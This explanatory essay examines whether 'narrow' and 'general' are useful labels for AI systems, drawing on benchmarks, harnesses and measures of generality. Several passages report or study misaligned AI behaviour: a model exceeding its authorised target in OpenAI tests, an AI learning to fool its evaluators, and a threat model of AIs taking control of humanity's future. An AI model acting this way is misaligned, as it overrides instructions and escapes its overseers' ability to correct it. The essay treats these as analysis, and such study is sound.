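# Beyond Narrow and General: Classifying AI Systems by Capability, Agency and Planning

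## What do "narrow" and "general" AI mean?

Narrow AI can perform only one task or a small set of related tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, journalists and policymakers have used these terms to classify AI systems since the early 2000s, and they often treat the distinction as a guide to how powerful or dangerous a system is.

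Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the textbook example of a narrow system because it could not play even draughts. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists both among the systems that outperform all humans, but only in the one domain each was built for.

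A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is harder to classify. Developers train it to predict the next word in text, but the finished model can translate a letter, summarise a contract, write a computer program or attempt a game of chess, with results that range from excellent to poor. It is plainly not narrow, but whether it is AGI depends on how many tasks "most" covers and which people it has to match.

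Under these two definitions, a system that does hundreds of kinds of task, all of them worse than a competent adult, is neither narrow nor AGI. This is because the definition of AGI requires both breadth, which the literature calls generality, and a standard of performance, meaning how well the system does each task compared with some group of people. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, that the two vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

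Definitions of AGI also differ. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) quotes two. OpenAI's is a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The other, which the article attributes to Google, is a machine with the ability to "understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can". OpenAI's definition requires autonomy and refers to economically valuable work rather than cognitive tasks. The one attributed to Google doesn't require autonomy, and it includes systems that can learn a task they cannot yet do. A machine that could master any intellectual problem but did nothing until somebody asked it a question would meet the second definition but arguably fail the first.

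### Where the words came from

People often use the older terms "weak" and "strong" AI to mean narrow and general AI, which causes a lot of confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced the older terms to make a point about minds. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) defines weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things.

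Searle's main example was a very narrow program, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program could work out that he had not eaten it. Some people claimed that the program understood the story, and that claim was enough to make it a case of strong AI in Searle's sense. Searle replied with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His written answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands none of them.

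Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument answered that the room as a whole might understand Chinese though the man does not. Even if Searle is right, his argument puts no limit on what a program can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are perfect. A machine could therefore do every job a person can and still not be strong AI as he meant it.

Writers on AGI usually credit the term "narrow AI" to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes an interview with the trade paper Computerworld in which he described the AI systems of the time as ones that "can emulate human intelligence within a narrow domain". The quotation expresses the idea but doesn't use the term, which appeared in his books by 2005. Kurzweil was defending the field. He said machine vision was already a $300 million business,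 but people stopped counting a problem as AI once somebody had solved it.

"Artificial general intelligence" made its first known appearance in a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, set three conditions for what he called advanced artificial general intelligence:

- The system rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed.
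- It can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge".
- People can use it in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

Gubrud's argument rests mainly on the third condition. He observed that people limit the pace of arms production and war because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A general replacement for the human brain, able to run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, would remove that limit. It would not need an inner life to do so, and Gubrud said explicitly that such systems need not be "conscious". His AGI is thus nearly the opposite of Searle's strong AI, since it depends entirely on what the machine can do in place of a person. He also doubted that real systems would closely match his definition, and expected them to be only roughly humanlike, to develop in unexpected forms and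 to bypass human equivalence altogether.

The phrase did not catch on, and a second group came up with it independently a few years later. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

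Some details of this history are uncertain. Goertzel's post dates the book's publication to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007, and in a later conversation he was unsure whether Legg or another researcher, Peter Voss, had made the suggestion. He did remember that part of the reasoning was the similarity between "AGI" and *g*, for general intelligence, which is what psychologists call the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. A drawback of this similarity is that it suggests a machine's abilities also rise and fall together.

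The title was meant to name research on broadly intelligent machines without insulting the rest of AI. In the 1990s and early 2000s, AI researchers earned money and academic respect by working on separate problems, such as speech recognition, and every working system did one thing. The few researchers who wanted to build a broadly intelligent machine were rather embarrassed about it. Goertzel told Musser that if you even talked about real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The name "Real AI" would have insulted other researchers because, as Goertzel put it in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense".

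The contrast between narrow and general AI therefore began as one between the systems that existed and those a few people hoped to build. It would have been useless for classifying actual systems, because none were general. Nobody had to decide how broad a system must be to count as general, or how to classify one that was broad but mediocre.

### Model, algorithm and system

The terms "narrow" and "general" can describe an AI's learning algorithm, the trained model or the deployed system, so anyone using them has to say which one they mean.

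A learning algorithm is the procedure that produces a model from data or experience. For a language model, the procedure has a neural network predict the next word in a passage of text, then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the correct word slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The trained model is the resulting set of parameters, which turns an input into an output. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* notes that the model's knowledge is frozen once training stops. A user can still put new information into the input, but this doesn't change the parameters.

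A learning algorithm and the model it produces can differ in breadth, and either can be the broader one. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one fairly general algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it produced a separate, narrow network for each game. Language models are trained to predict the next word, which looks like a single narrow task, much like playing chess, yet the resulting models can do a great many things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, explains this by saying that the task is special, because doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world.

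People who disagree about AGI are sometimes partly judging different things. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because the set of things one can ask them to do is open-ended. Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, denies that today's machines qualify, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the entire internet to learn. Both could be right about the facts and still disagree about what "AGI" means, because Agüera y Arcas is describing what trained models can do, while Bach is mostly criticizing how efficiently the algorithm learns. Bach also objects to the computing power that each query takes.

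The deployed system is the model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. People who use AI products use the whole system, and the harness can greatly affect its performance. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which checks executives' claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, gives an example. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puts AI systems into unfamiliar interactive environments where they have to work out the goal for themselves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

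The model was the same in both tests, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from the software outside it. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between Astra and a competitor's model, but the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do on such tasks when engineers fit the software to it. A harness can also widen the range of tasks a system can do. If a language model that plays chess poorly is connected to a chess engine, the combined system will play superb chess, although the model has not improved.

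### Capability, agency and planning

Capability is what a system can do, covering both its generality and its performance. Agency is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions in pursuit of goals. AlphaFold has almost no agency, since it only returns a predicted structure. A language model that can browse the web, run programs and work towards an objective for hours has much more. Planning is the ability to find a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, whether or not the system carries it out. Deep Blue, which chose each move by searching through long sequences of possible moves, could plan well, but only in chess.

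An AI system can have some of these properties without the others, which matters because people draw conclusions from how a system is classified. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI review that collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, separates three purposes for a definition: building the technology, studying its effects on society and regulating it. For the last two, the category is usually a proxy for something else the analyst cares about, and a proxy can fail. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to move the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries.

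"Narrow" and "general" are proxies too. A forecaster who hears that a system is narrow will expect the next version to do the same job better but nothing new. A safety analyst will look for accidents and misuse within that job, such as a wrong diagnosis from a medical program. When a system is called general, people expect that it will take on work nobody designed it for, that it could replace workers across whole industries and, in many discussions, that it will form plans and pursue its own goals. The expectations about new work follow fairly directly from breadth, but those about plans and goals need a separate argument because the standard definition of AGI mentions neither.

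## Why does the distinction mislead in safety analysis?

People label a system narrow or general partly to predict what could go wrong with it. The labels are poor predictors because "general" can refer to how many tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how it acquired its abilities or how it compares with people. It can also describe a model, an algorithm or a whole product. Two analysts can therefore agree that a system is general and still expect different dangers from it. People also draw two invalid inferences from the labels: that a narrow system is safe, and that a general one will pursue goals of its own.

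### Breadth and level

People increasingly use "AGI" as if generality and performance were the same thing. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who use the term now mean artificial superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than humans, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. The researchers who popularised the term saw human ability as one point on a longer scale, and Goertzel considered that point "arbitrary".

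An analyst who mixes up breadth and level can overrate or underrate a system. Somebody who heard in 2020 that a language model was general might have expected it to run a company, though it often failed to stay coherent over a long text. Underrating is probably the more dangerous mistake. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that if AI progress stays uneven, the first harms to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

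Averaging scores across skills hides a system that is strong in one dangerous skill and weak in the rest. Suppose one model scores 99 out of 100 on a dangerous skill and 30 on each of nine harmless ones, while another scores 40 on all ten. The first model averages about 37, so it looks weaker than the second even though it is the greater concern. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework at least grades breadth and performance separately.

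### Training and transfer

A system can do many tasks because its developers trained it on each one, or because it applies what it learned on some tasks to others. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls these the task-based and generalisation-based approaches to AI. He compares the task-based approach to electricity, which can power nearly anything, but only after somebody has designed the lamp or the motor. The AI agents that played StarCraft, Dota and Go were task-based, since each needed an enormous amount of practice at its own game. His example of the generalisation-based approach is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that achieved record results on many language tasks without being trained specifically for them.

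Safety testing is harder when a system's breadth comes from transfer than when it comes from separate training on each task. With separate training, the developer's list of training tasks is roughly a list of what the system can do, and testers can go through it item by item. A system whose breadth comes from transfer may have abilities that nobody trained it for, so no such list exists, and testers will find only the abilities they think to look for.

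Ngo expected the task-based approach to go a long way wherever data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce the first superhuman self-driving cars, and thought it might even automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company is harder to learn this way, because a chief executive's decisions about strategy or hiring depend on the firm, its competitors and the wider world, which developers can't realistically simulate, and there are too few chief executives for an AI to learn from. Ngo concluded that an AI would have to learn the necessary skills on other tasks and transfer them. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that the task-based approach would scale up to superhuman performance on complex tasks, so the two men disagreed about how far AI can get without much transfer.

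The two approaches have no sharp line between them because tasks can be counted in different ways. For example, AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then played opponents with quite different styles. This could count as a single task or as transfer between two similar ones.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo described three things people might mean by generality: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. He thought they were connected. A system can manage in a narrow domain with memorised rules of thumb, but these are not enough when the task is long, the setting is unfamiliar or the data is scarce.

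A high score doesn't show whether a system's skills transfer to new environments. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, run with Duke University. The model scored 97.1% in a familiar game environment, using a harness hand-built by engineers, and 0% in an unfamiliar one. Anyone who saw only the high score could easily have mistaken the engineers' preparation for generality in the model.

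### Model and harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in which Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%. The Standard harness, which produced the lower score, lets the model carry forward notes it writes during a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to achieve, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

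The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled once the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

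Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement on Sol, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize tested models in plain software because it wants to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers who build a system around it, and because it holds that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. This is a good objection to a harness made for one game, like the one in the Duke test. It is weaker against the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and condensed conversations are useful for almost any long task. Safety analysts have to consider the scores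 from both harnesses. If a rule set a threshold at 90%, Astra would fall below it in one harness and above it in the other, so a user could move Astra past the threshold without changing the model.

People can also credit a system with the achievements of related systems. Within days of the claims that Astra was AGI, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model generated the proof, while Astra helped formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

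### Which people and which tasks

Nobody can say whether a system is general without choosing a list of tasks and a group of people for comparison. ARC-AGI-3 is unusually explicit about both. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, its human baseline was the second-best of ten people playing each game for the first time. On each level, the score was the square of the number of actions the person needed divided by the number the AI needed:

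score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 12 scored 69%, and one that needed 100 scored 1%. An AI got a perfect score by being as efficient as a good beginner, and earned nothing extra for doing better. ARC Prize also compares Astra with the median person it tested, who needed more actions than Astra on 96% of levels. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither is with an expert, and all the tasks are unfamiliar games.

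The AGI claims of September 2026 were much less precise. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the day of Astra's release that Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered it AGI. Days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman didn't commit to a particular system. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes him as saying that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one".

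Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and he wrote in his post that he looked forward to another 400,000. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that he had announced AGI before and had recently called the term effectively meaningless. He may still be right, but his claim can't be checked without a definition of AGI.

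Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra meets only one or two of the criteria. OpenAI's own figures for Astra also vary greatly by task. They include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. These percentages have no common scale and don't on their own show how a person would do, but Astra would clearly look better if judged on mathematics than on computer work.

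Experts other than Agüera y Arcas and Bach also disagree about the same systems. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. He is comparing it with an experienced AI researcher, a much higher standard than a person playing an unfamiliar game for the first time.

Even an agreed test for AGI might be of limited use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AGI is a clear or actionable threshold (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They expect AI's main effects to depend on how it spreads through society over a long period, so knowing when a model passed the test would help little in predicting when those effects will come.

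### Four systems under each reading

The table applies these readings to a conventional chess engine, AlphaZero's learning algorithm, GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says can operate a computer and take on delegated tasks.

| Reading of "general" | Chess engine | AlphaZero's learning algorithm | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra as an agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
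| Does many kinds of task, at any level | Narrow | Narrow: one family of games | General | General |
| Matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks | Narrow | Narrow | Not general | Disputed |
| Handles new tasks without training on them | Narrow | Narrow: starts afresh with each game | General, with weak results | General, to an extent that depends on the harness |
| Label moved to another part | Broader: its search method suits many board games | Narrower: each trained network plays one game | Narrow: its training task is next-word prediction | Same model, but 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
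| Different task list or comparison | Narrow on any list longer than chess | General if the list is board games | General compared with earlier programs | Ahead of the median beginner at ARC-AGI-3, but short of Marcus and Brundage's standard |

The chess engine is narrow under every definition unless its search method is considered separately. AlphaZero's algorithm is general if the list of tasks contains only board games. GPT-3 is general unless the definition also requires skill, and Astra's label depends on the choice of test, harness and comparison group. The labels are thus most stable for old systems, which are already easy to classify.

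### Is a narrow system safe?

Narrowness limits where a system can do harm, so a narrow system's safety depends partly on its field. A chess engine can't do anything outside chess, so the worst it can do is play badly or help somebody cheat. Other narrow systems work in dangerous fields, so being narrow doesn't make them safe.

Specialised biological design tools are the standard example of narrow systems that could be dangerous. Researchers build them for medicine and basic science, and they may be unable to do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Transformer argues that a malicious expert wouldn't need AGI to develop a biological weapon, only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and makes a similar point about damaging cyber attacks. The expert would supply the goal and the general intelligence, and the model would supply the specialised skill. The article doesn't measure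 how much existing tools would help, so it can't establish how large the danger is. But if even one narrow system could do serious harm, we can't assume that a system is safe because it is narrow.

Narrowness makes some risks less likely. Transformer concedes that loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, depends on AGI.

In a separate essay, Ngo described further dangers from narrow, non-agentic AI. He thought such systems could let a small elite hold on to power indefinitely, because machines would do much of the work of control that now requires many people's cooperation. They could also help countries develop weapons that upset the balance between nuclear powers. He was especially concerned about manipulation, which suits the task-based approach. Developers could collect plenty of feedback from human subjects, persuading one person depends little on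 the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for the data to stay useful. A system could therefore become very good at manipulation without understanding much else.

Ngo was more sceptical of a scenario that he took from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had described a future in which human reasoning gradually loses influence to automated systems that pursue easily measured targets. A police force might, for example, use AI that reduces reported crime instead of crime itself. Ngo read this as a story about narrow AI and raised several objections:

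- Hiding the true crime rate from surveys, in the face of human opposition, would take broad reasoning and long-term planning. A system capable of this would be a misaligned general agent, which is a familiar concern and not a separate one.
- Broadly capable systems should be easier to train towards vague goals, because they could follow loosely worded instructions as people do.
- Governments and large companies are under too little competitive pressure to hand over control, and would probably act against an obvious disaster.

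Christiano replied that he had made no claim about narrowness or agency, and that both were largely separate from the risk he meant. The systems in his scenario could understand the world in detail. Their developers used trial and error, because developers who don't understand how a system works have to select it by results they can measure. Ngo accepted that he had misread the scenario and removed the discussion from one version of his essay.

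Ngo and Christiano still disagreed, but now about how training generalises. Developers can easily score short tasks, but many of the consequences people care about take years to appear. Ngo thought that an AI trained to follow a wide range of instructions would probably keep following instructions over longer periods. Christiano thought it might instead learn to do whatever its evaluators would rate highly. The two motives produce much the same behaviour until the AI can fool its evaluators. Christiano put the chance that developers could get the behaviour they intended, if they really tried, at roughly 25% to 75%. This dispute doesn't depend on how many tasks the system can do, and they reached it only after dropping the word "narrow".

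### Does a general system pursue goals?

Ngo divides the argument that AGI could be catastrophic into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He thinks each claim has a significant chance of coming true without a concerted effort to prevent it. Since he lists agency separately from intelligence, someone can expect highly intelligent general systems and still doubt that they will have large-scale goals.

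Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", sounds as if every intelligent system must have goals. Ngo's report instead defines intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. When a reader asked about the change, Ngo explained that Legg and Hutter build the goal into the environment, as a reward function that scores what the agent does. Like an exam, their measure shows how well an agent can do by someone else's marking scheme, but it doesn't show what the agent wants outside the test.

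Some definitions of AGI include agency. One from Goertzel and Pennachin requires a program that controls itself autonomously and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Any system that met this definition would be an agent, but showing that a system met it would take evidence of agency as well as breadth.

A general model could in principle answer questions and do nothing else, so breadth alone does not show that a system will have lasting goals or act as an agent. That conclusion needs a further premise. One might be that training on long tasks instils lasting goals. Another, which is part of the dispute about tools and agents, is that developers will turn general models into agents because agents are more useful. Both are plausible, but they are claims about training and markets that need their own evidence.

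Two general models can also behave very differently when they do act. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, and a different set-up might reverse the ranking. Still, the result suggests that knowing a model is general isn't enough to predict whether it will overstep its instructions.

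### The case for the old terms

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Though vague, the term was useful when every real system did one specific thing, such as recognising postcodes or filtering spam. People could use it to refer to something far more capable, and it hardly mattered which definition they had in mind. It also seemed possible that AI would meet all the definitions at about the same time, as it might have if it had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschool child to that of a PhD graduate.

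Ngo offered a similar defence when he spoke to Filan. He called AGI a pointer to a concept that researchers don't yet understand in detail, and noted that the industrial revolution began before anybody had a precise concept of energy. He also cited *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody paper that mocks the objection that machines can't be more intelligent than people because intelligence has too many dimensions. Size also has several dimensions, such as height, weight and width, yet some machines are obviously bigger than people.

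The parody works best for something like a lorry, which is bigger than a person in every dimension. A kilometre of sewing thread is much longer than a person but much lighter, so there is no useful answer to whether it is bigger. Today's AI systems are more like the thread. Toner makes essentially this point when she says their abilities are "highly jagged" and the best of them now meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human level in most ways but clearly general in some sense.

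Toner recommends that people who expect AI to bring a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. She suggests "superintelligence" as a looser term, which is just as fuzzy as "AGI" but still far enough beyond existing systems to indicate the direction of progress.

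## Can generality be measured apart from performance?

A measure of generality should distinguish a specialist from a mediocre all-rounder even when their average scores match. Researchers have made at least five serious attempts since 2007 to measure how intelligent or general a machine is, and most produce a single number that can't make this distinction. The others report breadth and skill separately, but their results still depend on which tasks someone chose.

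### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a definition that covered human intelligence and every other kind, and that was formal, objective and usable as a practical test. They started from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an optimal learning agent, and arrived at this measure:

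Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent. An environment μ is anything a computer program could simulate that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one of 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one of 10 bits.

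To see what the sum leaves out, suppose there are only four environments, with complexities of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

| Agent | Reward in the 1-bit environment | 2-bit | 3-bit | Other 3-bit | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mediocre all-rounder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Master of all but the simplest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

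All three agents get the same score, although one has mastered a single environment, another has mastered three and the third has mastered none. An agent needs breadth to get close to the maximum score, but a lower score doesn't show how much comes from breadth and how much from skill.

The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The weights have to be unequal, because a sum over infinitely many environments could otherwise be infinite. But simplicity is an odd measure of practical importance. A program that simulated a hospital would be very long, so skill at running the hospital would add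 almost nothing to an agent's score.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that the universal intelligence score is only asymptotically computable, so a computer could get ever closer to the exact score but never finish calculating it. They concede that turning the measure into a practical test, one of the original aims, is not straightforward.

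### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only the output of intelligence. Developers can give a system great skill at any number of tasks by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice, and it may still be unable to cope with anything new. His measure therefore divides by both. Leaving out the weights on tasks and the averaging over different courses of training, it is roughly:

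intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two systems with priors worth 10 units reach the same skill at an equally unfamiliar game, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 990. The denominator, priors plus experience, is 20 for the first system and 1,000 for the second, so the first scores 50 times higher, though an ordinary test would show no difference between them.

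Chollet's measure of learning efficiency separates intelligence from performance very well, but efficiency is not the same as breadth. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues that a more intelligent system in Chollet's sense is also more general, because it can apply its intelligence to a wider range of skills. That is true only if efficiency carries over from one kind of skill to another. A system might learn board games extremely quickly and never learn to hold a conversation. Chollet ties his measure to a stated scope of tasks, so somebody has to choose the scope, and an average over those tasks can hide a gap in the system's abilities, just as Legg and Hutter's sum can.

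*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the ARC-AGI benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

GPT-6 Astra's results make this worry more pressing. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the top models scored below 1%, and Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. About six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human solvers. It also reports ARC Prize's caution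 that closed, deterministic puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's ratio. It counts the actions a system takes inside a game, but not the vast amount of text and practice used to train the model. Unfamiliar games limit the advantage this training gives, but Chollet wanted general AI to start from roughly the same prior knowledge as people, and Astra doesn't. Astra's score is good evidence that it learns new games of this type efficiently, but weaker evidence that it is intelligent by his full definition.

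### Capability and generality as two numbers

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate breadth from skill in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They define generality as comprehensive performance up to a level of difficulty, rather than success at everything, because any agent with limited resources must fail at some point.

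To apply the method, an evaluator gives every task a difficulty, h, and plots the share of tasks the system solves, p(h), at each difficulty. Three quantities follow from the curve:

capability = ∫ p(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h p(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

The integrals are easier to follow if we imagine that each kind of task has a breaking point, the difficulty at which the system starts to fail. Capability is then the average of these breaking points, and spread is their standard deviation.

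Two systems can have the same capability but different generality. On a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, an even system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. All its breaking points are at 5, so its capability is 5, its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. A patchy system solves half the tasks at every difficulty, as though its breaking point were 0 on half the kinds of task and 10 on the rest. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

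A patchy system could be superb at half of all subjects and useless at the others. It would have the same average score as a system that performs evenly across subjects, but this method distinguishes the two. A system that is broad but mediocre has high generality and low capability.

Neither the capability score nor the generality score is much use alone. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes an earlier version that sorts tasks into bins by difficulty and measures how much a system's results vary within each bin. If they don't vary in any bin, generality is again infinite. This happens whether a system solves every task or fails every task, and only the capability scores of the two systems differ.

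The method's main weakness is that somebody has to decide how difficult each task is. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call their measures "non-populational" because they don't rank a system against a population of people or machines, but the difficulty ratings may still depend on one. If difficulty is based on how often people fail, a language model that proves hard theorems but fails a simple visual puzzle will look uneven. The same model will look much more even if difficulty is based on how often language models fail, because the puzzle then counts as hard. A generality score is therefore informative only alongside the difficulty scale used to calculate it.

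### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid instead of a formula, with six levels of performance and a division between narrow and general systems. General systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. The examples below are the paper's own approximate placements from September 2023.

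| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
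| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

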